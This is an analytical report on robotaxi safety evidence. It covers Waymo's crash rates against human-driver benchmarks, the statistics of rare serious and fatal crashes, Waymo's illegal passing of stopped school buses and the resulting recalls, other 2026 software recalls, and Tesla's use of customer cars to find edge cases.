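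By the end of 2022, Waymo had driven less than a million driverless miles. Over that distance, human drivers in Phoenix would average about two injury crashes and 0.1 crashes with a serious injury. Waymo then drove 14 times as far in Phoenix in 2023 as it had in 2022. Its driverless crash record was far too short to justify that step. Waymo says it instead uses a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use) to decide whether a system is ready, and uses crash statistics to check the decision afterwards.

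In 2026, Waymo went back to earlier stages of its rollout for new cities and a new vehicle. In Dallas and Houston, it admitted riders from an interest list in February and opened the service to everyone in August. By then it had carried nearly 150,000 people in Dallas and more than 100,000 in Houston. In July, Waymo announced that its cars in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa would soon drive without a specialist behind the wheel, with only employees as passengers at first. Its new Hyundai Ioniq 5s began with a specialist on board, although Waymo's other models were already driving without one.

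Waymo adds airports and freeways in their own stages. Its driverless cars stayed off freeways through the end of 2024. When the Dallas service opened to everyone, Waymo was still testing its cars at the terminals of Love Field airport. It was also about to start driverless tests on the city's freeways, which it called the final step before offering those routes to the public.

### The record through June 2026

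Waymo publishes crash results for five areas, which don't yet include Dallas, Houston or the other new cities. Compared with average human drivers over the same distance, its cars had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, 82% fewer with any injury, and 82% fewer in which an airbag went off in any vehicle. These figures include crashes regardless of who was at fault.

In the table, the serious-crash counts are calculated from Waymo's published rates and percentages, and the expected numbers are rounded.

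| Area | Driverless miles | Serious crashes, Waymo | Serious crashes expected of human drivers | Injury crashes per million miles, Waymo | Injury crashes per million miles, human drivers | Fewer injury crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 1 | 10 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 million | 2 | 33 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0 | 10 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
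| Austin | 21.1 million | 0 | 4 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0 | 2 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |
| All | 271.3 million | 3 | 58 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

Waymo's injury rate varies little between cities, from 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles, while the human rate varies more than threefold. That variation in the human rate accounts for most of the difference between Waymo's 65% reduction in Los Angeles and its 90% reduction in San Francisco. If San Francisco's human drivers had crashed only as often as those in Los Angeles, Waymo's reduction there would have been 73%. The percentages therefore depend heavily on how Waymo estimates the human rate.

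### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

To compare its cars with human drivers, Waymo starts with police crash records and mileage estimates for the counties where it operates, then narrows them to passenger vehicles on roads other than freeways. It counts crashed vehicles, not crashes, for both groups. It excludes incidents in which nothing touched the Waymo car or the car was legally parked, because police data also leave out human drivers' vehicles in those situations.

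Some parts of a city are more dangerous than others, and a taxi spends more time in busy districts than most private cars do. Since October 2024, Waymo has adjusted for this by dividing each area into small map cells and calculating

benchmark = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

where r is the human crash rate in a cell and w is the share of Waymo's miles driven there. Suppose human drivers have 6 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving downtown. Their average is 2.8. If Waymo does 60% of its driving downtown, its benchmark is 4.4, because that is how often human drivers would crash if they drove where Waymo drives.

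The adjustment can't account for time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages. This probably makes Waymo's record look worse than it should if its cars do more of their driving late at night, when human crash rates are higher.

Waymo also corrects for injury crashes not reported to the police. NHTSA estimates that 32% go unreported, so Waymo divides the police count by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%. The correction is reasonable because Waymo has to report every alleged injury, but the 32% is a national estimate and may be wrong for particular cities. Waymo doesn't correct the serious-injury or airbag benchmarks, so those results don't depend on the estimate.

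Waymo has changed which crash outcomes it compares. Waymo (2025) explains in its data release notes that it stopped displaying police-reported crashes in June 2025 because California's police records miss many crashes that only damage property. In September 2025, it announced that it would also drop its comparison of crashes with any damage, however slight, because NHTSA's reporting thresholds had changed. Both reasons are sound, but Waymo's advantage had been smaller or less certain on these measures. *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues), which covers 7.1 million miles to October 2023, reports a reduction of 85% for injury crashes and 55% for police-reported ones. For crashes with any damage or injury, three of the six comparisons were not statistically significant.

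### Three serious crashes against 58

Waymo reports 55 fewer serious crashes than expected of human drivers, a reduction of 94.82%. Dividing 55 by 0.9482 gives 58 expected crashes, so Waymo's cars were in three.

Three is a small count, and the fleet could have been lucky. An exact Poisson interval shows how lucky. Its upper limit is the average m at which a fleet would have only a 2.5% chance of three or fewer crashes:

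e^(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2 + m³/6) = 0.025

The solution is m = 8.77. The lower limit is 0.62, the average at which three or more crashes would have a 2.5% chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.62 to 8.77 crashes over 271.3 million miles, or from 0.2 to 3.2 per 100 million miles. That is 85% to 99% fewer than the 58 crashes expected of human drivers over the same distance.

Chance alone can't explain the difference. Even at the upper limit, the human benchmark would have to be more than six times too high for Waymo's cars to be no safer than human drivers. San Francisco's benchmark matters most because it accounts for more than half of the 58 expected crashes. If the serious-crash rate in San Francisco were as low as in Los Angeles, the expected total would fall to about 38, and Waymo's cars would still have at least 77% fewer serious crashes than expected.

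A more realistic worry is that Waymo's count misses some serious crashes. Waymo requests police reports only for crashes that its own report to NHTSA lists as serious or fatal, and it counts a crash only if the police also recorded a serious injury or death. The human benchmark requires only the police record. If Waymo called an injury moderate and the police called it serious, Waymo's count would leave the crash out, but the benchmark would include it if a human had been driving. Waymo also marks a crash as "unknown" if it hasn't obtained the police report by the time it publishes. But even if Waymo had missed five serious crashes, raising its total from three to eight, that total would still be 86% below the human figure, with an interval of 73% to 94%.

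### Why Waymo gives no figure for deaths

Waymo includes deaths in its "serious injury or worse" category but doesn't report them separately because, it says, it still has too few miles for a statistically significant result. At the national rate of 0.018 vehicles in fatal crashes per million miles, human drivers would average about 4.9 such vehicles over the distance Waymo has driven. The table shows the probability that a fleet no safer than human drivers would have a given number or fewer over that distance.

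| Fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles | Chance of this many or fewer at the human rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% |
| 1 | 4% |
| 2 | 13% |
| 3 | 28% |

One or two fatal crashes are enough to turn strong evidence into hardly any. The comparison ignores fault, so even a crash in which a speeding driver hits a stopped Waymo counts. The local benchmarks could also differ from the national rate.

Combining deaths with serious injuries gives Waymo enough expected crashes for a clear result. It also avoids counting a change as a safety improvement when crashes that would have caused serious injuries cause deaths instead. But the combined figure can't show whether deaths have fallen as much as serious injuries. Nationally, about one in six of the human-driven vehicles in the combined category is in a fatal crash, so a large drop in serious injuries could hide a much smaller drop in deaths.

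Waymo says it will report deaths separately once it calculates that a result is likely to be significant. For now, it cites simulations in which its software avoided most of a set of real fatal crashes.

### Which crashes disappeared

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) was the first peer-reviewed study to draw statistical conclusions about a driverless service's serious crashes. It covers 56.7 million miles through January 2025 and sorts crashes into 11 types. Waymo's rate of injury crashes between vehicles at intersections was 96% lower than the human benchmark, with a confidence interval of 87% to 99%. None of the 11 types showed a statistically significant increase over the benchmark.

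The intersection result has lasted. Waymo's figures for injury crashes through June 2026, over nearly five times the distance, are as follows.

| Type of injury crash | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| One vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
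| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Following from an earlier collision | 55 | 23 | 59% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Almost half of the injury crashes that Waymo's cars avoided were at intersections. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* supports this without using mileage. Intersection crashes and single-vehicle crashes both make up a smaller share of driverless cars' crashes than of human drivers' crashes.

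Rear-end collisions make up almost half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes. In most of them, another driver probably hit the Waymo. In the insurance institute's data, which include less severe crashes, another vehicle hit the Waymo in 13 two-vehicle rear-end crashes, and the Waymo hit the other vehicle in two. A robotaxi can leave more room ahead, but it has less control over how closely the driver behind follows.

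Teoh and colleagues found that Waymos were hit from behind 40% less often per mile than human drivers. The interval runs from 65% less often to 3% more often, so the cars may have no advantage here, but there is no sign that they are hit much more often. This is relevant to the suspicion that Waymos brake unexpectedly and cause other drivers to hit them.

The comparison with human drivers is least certain for head-on crashes. Waymo's cars were in nine head-on crashes that set off an airbag, compared with an expected 13 for human drivers, and the difference is not statistically significant.

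### Two checks from the insurance world

In a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Teoh and colleagues removed minor crashes from Waymo's total instead of adding unreported crashes to the human total. They began with 1,692 reports to NHTSA from all companies, merged duplicates to get 977 incidents, and kept 736 crashes on public roads with the automation engaged. They then read each description and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and they settled other cases by discussion.

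Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes that met this criterion in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same regions and years had 4.06 per million miles, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with an interval of 60% to 75%.

This judgement affects the result. The researchers were confident that a person would have reported 25 of the 64 crashes. They marked the other 39 as "maybe" and counted them against Waymo to be cautious. If they had counted only the 25 clear cases, the reduction would be 88%. But company reports mentioned police involvement in 16% of the crashes that the researchers had judged not worth reporting. Across all companies, police were involved in about 180 crashes, while the researchers counted 159, so using police involvement as the test would make driverless cars look somewhat worse.

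The results vary widely by city.

| Region | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% fewer |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% fewer |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% more |

Austin's figure is based on two crashes in 555,000 miles. An exact confidence interval runs from 87% fewer crashes than human drivers to nearly four times as many. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles there and, by its own method, had 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

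In San Francisco, Waymo's 25 crashes give an interval of roughly 4% to 58% fewer crashes than human drivers, so the advantage is barely significant. But there are two good reasons to think the human rate is too low. Teoh and colleagues used the whole San Francisco urban region, including Oakland and other nearby areas, while Waymo drove mostly in the dense city itself. The police records also appear to miss many minor crashes. Injury crashes make up 53% of the reported human crashes in San Francisco but only 29% in Phoenix, as expected if San Francisco's drivers or police often leave minor damage unrecorded. For injury crashes alone, Waymo's rate in San Francisco was about 76% lower than the human rate.

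Insurance claims provide a check that doesn't depend on police reports. The reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared liability claims from people who said a Waymo had injured them or damaged their property with claims against human drivers from the same postal areas. Their first study covered 3.8 million miles and found 76% fewer property-damage claims and no injury claims. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises the second, which covered 25.3 million miles and found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims.

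Liability claims against Waymo leave out some of its crashes because, if another driver runs into the back of a stopped Waymo, that driver's insurer would normally pay. Waymo's cars are rear-ended far more often than they rear-end other cars, which is consistent with the reduction in claims being larger than the reduction in police-reportable crashes.

### Testing the objections

Waymo's employees built the benchmarks and counted the crashes behind the 95% figure, and the company has an interest in the result. But Waymo publishes the identification number of each crash report it uses, so outsiders can check its crash classifications against NHTSA's files. It also discloses mistakes in its release notes, such as a file that marked eight injury crashes as having no injuries.

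The outside studies are less independent than they look. Swiss Re worked with Waymo. Two of the insurance institute's three researchers had earlier helped Waymo staff and others write a checklist for such studies, and the institute took both the crash descriptions and the mileage from Waymo. Cruise's incomplete reports show that companies don't always report fully, even when the law requires it. But even if Waymo had overstated its mileage by 10%, the reduction in injury crashes would only fall from 82% to 80%.

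In 2024, when Waymo had driven 22 million driverless miles, NBC Bay Area reported that transportation experts, including some who had worked with Waymo and Cruise on human benchmarks, thought it might be too early for firm conclusions. It is no longer too early for firm conclusions about injury crashes in the five areas, but it may still be too early for conclusions about deaths or about cities where Waymo has just started.

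Because Waymo pools results from different software versions, a good early record could hide a recent decline. Waymo replies that most of the miles are recent, and comparing its successive updates gives a rough test of this. Waymo earlier reported 35 fewer serious crashes, a 92% reduction, and 544 fewer injury crashes, an 82% reduction, over about 170 million miles through December 2025. Those figures imply three serious crashes and about 120 injury crashes.

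Subtracting these figures from the June 2026 totals leaves about 100 million miles with no serious crashes, where human drivers would have had about 20. Over the same miles, there were about 64 injury crashes against 360 expected, again an 82% reduction. A few of these miles are older, because the later total also includes Atlanta, and late police reports could still add a serious crash. But Waymo's record doesn't depend on early versions of its software. Six-month totals still can't reveal a bad release that Waymo withdrew after a few days.

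The human benchmark is an average that includes drunk, distracted and reckless drivers, as well as old cars. Teoh and colleagues point out that beating it doesn't make a car "safe", and that it is equally legitimate to compare a robotaxi with how well people could drive. Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on current roads, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive drivers cover.

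Swiss Re's second study tests the effect of newer cars. Compared with human drivers in cars from model years 2018 to 2021, Waymo had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims. This implies that drivers of the newer cars had only about 14% to 20% fewer claims than average, far too few to explain Waymo's advantage. The comparison doesn't settle Koopman's point about deaths, because liability claims mostly concern harm to other people, while much of a new car's benefit is protection for its own occupants.

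A Waymo can crash with nobody inside, whereas a human-driven car always contains someone who can be hurt. Of the 64 Waymos in the insurance institute's comparison, 31 were empty, and 25 of those were in crashes that injured nobody. Of the 33 occupied Waymos, 18 were in crashes that injured nobody. If the empty cars had been in injury crashes as often as the occupied ones, Waymo would have had almost 40% more injury crashes (counting those of unknown severity as injuries), and the institute's reduction in injury crashes would have been about 74% instead of 81%. Waymo notes that its airbags fire whether or not anyone is inside, and airbag crashes fell by about as much as injury crashes.

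Empty cars also add traffic. With 82% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, Waymo reduces the total only if more than 18% of its miles, including the empty ones, replace miles that people would have driven. The share is probably well above that, though this depends on how passengers would otherwise have travelled. A Waymo trip that replaces a train journey, for example, adds a small risk of a crash and removes no human driving. Waymo's argument that its service could raise total crashes only by increasing all driving by more than 80% is therefore based on the wrong calculation.

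Waymo excludes freeways from both its own data and the human data, so the comparison is fair for surface streets but can't be applied to its freeway service. Even on surface streets, the roads differ. In the institute's study, nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Human drivers had a fifth of their crashes on surface roads with limits above 45 mph, where Waymo had none. Without mileage by speed limit, nobody can calculate how much this difference in roads helps Waymo's results. Waymo's map-cell adjustment should remove part of the difference, though a single cell can contain both a fast road and a quiet one.

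Waymo's cars can ask people for advice remotely, so their crash record doesn't show how they would perform entirely alone. Waymo replies that remote assistance has always been part of its design and that an outside audit found it met industry practice. For someone deciding whether to take a ride, the relevant crash rate is that of the car and its assistants together. But that rate applies only while help is available, and hundreds of cars can need help at once, as happened during the San Francisco power cut.

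Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* objects that the institute's study leaves out Waymos that block emergency vehicles, park in bike lanes or drive past school buses. A Waymo that illegally passes a stopped school bus affects the injury count only if it hits a child.

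## Waymo's failures around stopped school buses

When a US school bus stops to load or unload children, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop arm, a hinged stop sign on the driver's side. Every state requires drivers in both directions to stop, at least on two-lane roads without a median. Between May 2025 and January 2026, school districts in Atlanta and Austin recorded 33 cases of driverless Waymos passing school buses despite these signals. No child was hurt. Waymo changed its software in November 2025, but its cars continued to pass stopped buses.

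### From the first reports to the federal query

Six of the Atlanta cases happened between May and 11 November 2025, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). On 22 September, a Waymo came out of a side street to the right of a stopped bus and stopped. It then drove around the front of the bus, close to children getting off, and down the other side past the stop arm.

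NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that the local television station WXIA-TV aired video of a Waymo driving around a bus that month. A media report led NHTSA to open an investigation on 17 October. The agency's opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), lists one incident and no crashes. But Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, and NHTSA thought there had very likely been other incidents.

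Waymo installed a fix across its fleet between 5 and 17 November. On 5 November it told the Austin school district that the updates were in place, but the district counted five more violations by 20 November, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Some of the cars involved may not have received the update yet. The district, which by then had documented 19 violations, demanded that Waymo stop driving during the morning and afternoon hours when school buses run. In an email titled *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office asked Waymo whether it would comply and whether it planned a recall.

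The district told CBS News that Waymo had refused to suspend service (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025). By 1 December, the count was 20. On 10 December, Waymo filed a recall, a formal notice of a safety defect and its remedy, covering 3,067 cars. Every car already had the November software, so the recall did not change how they drove.

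Four more violations followed in Austin, the last on 12 January 2026, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. These brought the city's total to 24. The NTSB opened its own investigation on 23 January, and Atlanta's count had risen to nine by the end of the month, according to Blad's *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (2026).

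On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened recall query RQ26006, which covers 2,895 Waymos. The agency will examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a news report based on NHTSA's filing, quotes the agency as saying that "a majority" of the incidents identified in the first investigation happened after 17 November 2025. The query could lead to a new or wider recall, but opening it does not mean NHTSA has found that the fix failed.

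Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements around school buses and had received no citations since March (Reuters, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). EcoloAuto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* adds that Waymo will answer NHTSA's questions and supports further discussion of how recalls should work for software that keeps changing.

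The fix may have helped even though most of the incidents came after it. Waymo's cars drove roughly 18 million miles with the faulty software between its wide release in mid-September and 17 November. They drove about 50 million miles in the first three months of 2026 alone, so the later incidents could outnumber the earlier ones even if the rate per mile had fallen by half.

The public counts seem to be far from complete. Austin and Atlanta had reported 25 violations between them by 20 November 2025, and they reported only eight more by the end of January. If NHTSA's total includes the first 25, it must also include more than 25 later ones, because the later incidents are the majority. Those would have to come mostly from Waymo's own reports or from after January. NHTSA's filing lists eight citations from Austin but keeps both the total and the number of incidents reported by Waymo confidential.

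### Perception, decision and human backup

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation of the defect. The software had long included features to keep the car from holding up priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' movements. After that, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus sometimes drove on because the software classified it as blocking the bus. The software had detected the bus and the need to yield, so the failure was in prediction and planning. The fix made the software prioritize staying stopped for a bus with its signals on over getting out of its way.

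That fault can't explain every case. Waymo says it appeared only with the August release, but Atlanta's first report dates from May. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November. By then, the two districts had reported about twice that many violations.

Perception seems to have failed in the Atlanta incident of 22 September. According to ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?*, Waymo said the car had approached from an angle where the flashing lights and stop sign were not visible. This is plausible, because the stop arm is on the left of the bus and the car came from the right. It is less clear why the car continued once it had rounded the front of the bus and the stop arm was ahead of it. Even without seeing the lights, a human driver who saw children stepping off a school bus would also have had good reason to wait.

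On 12 January 2026, the human backup also failed. The NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes a bus picking up children in Austin at 7:55 a.m. on an undivided five-lane road. The morning was clear, and the bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three human drivers then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

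The Waymo sent a query to remote assistance about whether this was a school bus with active signals. While it waited, a fourth human driver went past. An assistant in Michigan answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the extended stop arms, with a fifth human driver behind it.

The car detected enough to stop, but its software needed help to recognise flashing lights and two stop signs in daylight. The assistant then gave the wrong answer, and the NTSB has not yet explained why. The design was also weak, because it let one wrong answer override the car's decision to stop. The car should need stronger evidence to go than to stay, because passing a bus that is still loading can kill a child, while waiting behind one that has finished loses only a minute or so. It could have asked a second assistant, for example, or waited until its cameras showed the stop arms folding away.

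The November fix couldn't have prevented this violation even if it had worked perfectly, because it addressed cars that drove on to get out of the bus's way, and this car failed for a different reason.

Relying on assistants also limits how safe the cars can be. If the cars ask about one stopped bus in 20, and assistants wrongly answer "No" one time in 100, the cars will illegally pass one bus in 2,000 even if the software makes no mistakes of its own. To get below one in 10,000, the assistants would have to be wrong less than once in 500 answers. Nearly six weeks before the January incident, NHTSA told Waymo in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) to explain how a car or an assistant decides whether to pass a stopped bus.

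### Why the crash record missed it and bus cameras didn't

NHTSA's Standing General Order covers crashes, and none of these cars hit anything. The lack of collisions is weak evidence that the passes were safe. Even if one illegal pass in 1,000 hit a child, 33 passes would have a 97% chance of causing no collisions. The Austin district told NHTSA that one Waymo passed a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road. Children were visible in seven of the first 22 Austin recordings, according to The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows*.

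Waymo responded to several of these reports by saying that its cars have 12 times fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers. That may well be true, but a fleet can be excellent at avoiding people overall and still have a dangerous fault in a situation that makes up a tiny share of its driving.

A crash count can also include crashes in which the car may have done better than a human driver would have. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo hit a girl who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near her school in Santa Monica, leaving her with minor injuries. Waymo says that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph, and estimates from a model that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. NHTSA is investigating whether the car should have been driving more cautiously near a school.

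The Austin evidence came from cameras that the district put on all 519 of its buses in 2024 to catch human drivers. The camera company's software flags possible violations, its staff discard the doubtful ones, and the district's police decide whether to send the car's owner a citation. Because the cameras are on the buses, they record a violation even if the car's software detects nothing unusual.

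Waymo found part of the problem itself. Its monitoring detected a car that slowed to 5 mph for a bus on 22 September and then drove on. In October, its engineers traced the cause while investigating a rise in such events. Without the districts' recordings, though, outsiders would have had little reason to doubt that the November update had solved the problem.

Districts without such recordings may have missed violations. The Los Angeles school district told Blad that it had no documented incidents, although Waymo has driven about three times as far there as in Austin. The cars may have committed fewer violations in Los Angeles, or the violations may not have been filmed. State laws also differ on whether drivers must stop for a bus on wider roads.

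Waymo says it performs better around school buses than human drivers do, and this could be true. Five human drivers passed the bus on 12 January, and Blad cites a survey-based estimate of 42 million illegal passes a year nationwide. When Waymo had received 24 citations, Austin's police had issued more than 7,000 to all drivers. Travis Pickford, an assistant chief of the district's police, replied that about 98% of people who received one citation did not receive a second.

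A fair comparison between Waymo's cars and human drivers needs the number of violations per stopped school bus for both. Waymo's cars all run the same software, so the fleet's 23 repeat violations can be counted as one driver's, but the fleet has many cars on the road at once and meets far more school buses than any person. NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each of its cars had encountered a stopped school bus, but neither has published the answer.

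### What it would take to prove the fix

RAND's formula for driving without a failure also works for school buses if encounters replace miles. To show with 95% confidence that a car illegally passes fewer than one stopped bus in 10,000, the number of encounters without a violation must be at least

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0001) ≈ 30,000

Waymo's chief safety officer told CBS News in January 2026 that its cars handle "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" (*NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*). Reaching 30,000 encounters would take 15 weeks of term time at 2,000 a week, or six weeks at 5,000. That makes the test practical for Waymo, unlike a test for deaths. But to complete it between installing the fix on 17 November and filing the recall on 10 December, the company would have needed about 9,000 encounters a week.

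Small tests are of little use for finding a fault this rare. Waymo linked 12 citations over about seven weeks to the August release. If its cars met 3,000 stopped buses a week, they received one citation per 1,750 encounters. At that rate, a test with 300 stopped buses would have had an 84% chance of missing the fault. The true violation rate was higher, since many buses have no cameras, so the chance of missing it would have been lower.

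In early December, the Austin district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses of different makes for four hours, and Waymo brought two cars. Even if each car had approached a bus every two minutes, the session would have produced 240 encounters, enough to rule out only violation rates above about one in 80. The district's transport director says two or three more violations followed. Waymo has said it worked with the district to collect data on different light patterns. That is a better use for such a session, because examples of unfamiliar lights can help engineers improve the cars' perception.

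The early counts from Austin couldn't show whether the fix had helped. The district recorded 19 violations in roughly the first 13 weeks of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. It recorded five more in the next eight weeks, about three of which were holidays, or about one per school week. A drop that small could easily be chance. If Waymo's cars were driving more in Austin by then, the rate per bus encountered may have fallen further. Waymo believed the update had already made its cars better than human drivers in these situations, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*.

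The 30,000 encounters also have to resemble the ones the cars will meet later. Suppose 2% of stopped buses are on the far side of a wide road at dawn, and the cars illegally pass one in 200 of those but none of the others. The overall rate is one in 10,000, but a test on suburban streets at midday would find no violations however long it ran. Buses also stop at the same places every day, so 30,000 encounters might cover only a few hundred stops. And "school bus encounters" may include buses that are moving or have their signals off, which don't test whether the car will wait.

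The software must also stay the same throughout the test. At 2,000 encounters a week, the test takes longer than the roughly nine weeks between the faulty software's wide release and its full replacement.

Waymo says it has had no citations since March, a period that covers about 24 weeks of school, or 48,000 encounters at 2,000 a week. This is weaker evidence than 48,000 encounters without a violation, because a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records it and the police act on it. If a violation would be cited in a tenth of encounters, the record is equivalent to 4,800 clean ones, which rules out violation rates above about one in 1,600. Waymo has presumably also changed its software several times since March. Camera footage from every district where it operates, matched to the software version in each car, would be much better evidence.

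### Floods, closed freeways and smoke

Waymo and Zoox recalled software over three other hazards in 2026, each time after an event involving driverless cars in traffic. The table is based on the companies' recall reports, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Reports* 26E026, 26E035 and 26E044 (all 2026).

| Hazard | Cars recalled | Events behind the recall | First response | Software fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
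| Flooded roads (Waymo) | 3,791 | One, on 20 April | Kept cars away from fast roads at risk of flooding, the same day | Still in development when Waymo filed on 6 May |
| Freeway construction zones (Waymo) | 3,871 | Six in Phoenix in April, seven in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May | Restricted freeway driving, then improved its handling of known closures | Installed 16–29 June |
| Heavy smoke at a fire (Zoox) | 105 | One, on 20 June | Strengthened measures to keep cars away from fires | Released 15 July |

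On a road with a 40 mph limit, the flooded car's perception system correctly detected water that the car might not be able to cross, but the car slowed down and drove into it anyway. Engineers could have found this failure before a real flood by simulating one or by reviewing what the software was designed to do. The recall covers software going back to March 2022, so Waymo's cars had driven more than 200 million driverless miles before this failure led to a recall.

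As with the school buses, Waymo's first fix for cars driving into construction zones left them another way to make the same mistake. In Phoenix, six cars failed to recognise signs closing freeway ramps and drove into planned roadworks. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars recognised and responded to closures. A month later, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo says the software may not have recognised the construction zone, or may have put avoiding other freeway hazards first.

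Koopman argues in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* that Waymo should have investigated after the first event on 11 April instead of waiting for five more on 19 April. He's right that one event was enough, since any car running that software might have done the same at that closure. Waymo could also have tested for this with cones and signs on a closed track before offering driverless freeway rides.

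Zoox recalled its software after a single event. One of its empty cars drove through heavy smoke into a fire scene with no cones around it, then braked hard, swerved and stopped. A remote worker helped it reverse out. Zoox looked for similar events, found none, and filed the recall 26 days later. A smoke machine on a test track might have revealed the weakness, but an engineer would have had to think of combining smoke with an unmarked emergency scene.

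The companies didn't test enough how their cars would respond to floods, roadworks, smoke and school buses. These are all familiar hazards, so the companies didn't need millions of miles to learn that their cars would meet them.

The August school-bus fault would have been hard to find on a track because it appeared so rarely. Road tests before that release may also have included few school buses, since much of the testing probably took place during the summer holidays. But Waymo had recordings of earlier encounters, and replay works unusually well here because a stopped bus doesn't need to react to the car. Engineers could have run the August release on several thousand recorded stops and looked for any in which it would have moved the car while the stop arm was still out.

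## Tesla's use of customer cars and supervised miles

Tesla can look for rare situations in millions of its customers' cars, while Waymo looks for them in recordings from a few thousand robotaxis. Many Tesla customers use Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a Level 2 system that follows a route while the customer supervises. Tesla also cites its customers' miles as evidence of safety. It runs a robotaxi service on a modified version of FSD.

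### How customers' cars find edge cases

A car can't upload everything its cameras record, so Tesla's engineers write triggers, conditions that make the car save and upload a short clip. In a 2021 conference talk, Andrej Karpathy, who then led Tesla's AI team, described 221 triggers written for a project to replace radar with cameras. One caught moments when the camera and radar readings didn't match, and another caught objects that flickered in and out of detection.

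Tesla also runs new software in "shadow mode", where it receives the same camera images as the software in use but can't control the car. If the driver brakes when the shadow software would have kept going, the mismatch can trigger an upload.

At an investor event in 2019, Karpathy explained how Tesla had used customers' cars to train and test a network that predicted when another car would cut in. The cars sent clips of cut-ins, and a computer labelled the earlier frames automatically, since the recording showed what happened next. Engineers trained the network on these clips and ran it in shadow mode, where it made predictions without influencing the driving. They collected the cut-ins it missed and the ones it wrongly predicted, retrained it on those, and repeated the process before letting it influence the driving. Tesla's radar project went through seven rounds of shadow mode.

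Tesla's current AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, says the company still extracts corner cases from customers' driving and feeds them back into the model, according to *Tesla FSD Now 2x Safer Than Manual Driving Across 12B Miles*, a blog post by the vendor Basenor. Outsiders can see what a new release does on the road, but they can't check which clips the cars sent, what the triggers missed or which improvements came from customers' cars.

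### What a huge fleet can and can't find

Scale is the best argument for this method. Tesla puts its manually driven US fleet at over three million cars, which cover more than 30 billion miles a year across every state. That is nearly 600 million miles a week, more than twice the total distance Waymo's cars have travelled without a human driver. Tesla's customers also drive through blizzards and on farm tracks, whereas Waymo's published record comes from five urban areas where it seldom snows.

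In Koopman's example of 100,000 very rare kinds of surprise, a billion miles of testing would reveal only about 1,000 of those kinds. Tesla's fleet would encounter about 26,000 of them in 30 billion miles.

Tesla's engineers learn only about the encounters that a trigger uploads. If triggers caught a random 1% of encounters, Tesla would receive about 300 kinds of encounter a year, as many as from 300 million miles of driving in which it caught everything. In practice the misses aren't random, and a fault that no trigger matches can stay hidden however far the fleet drives.

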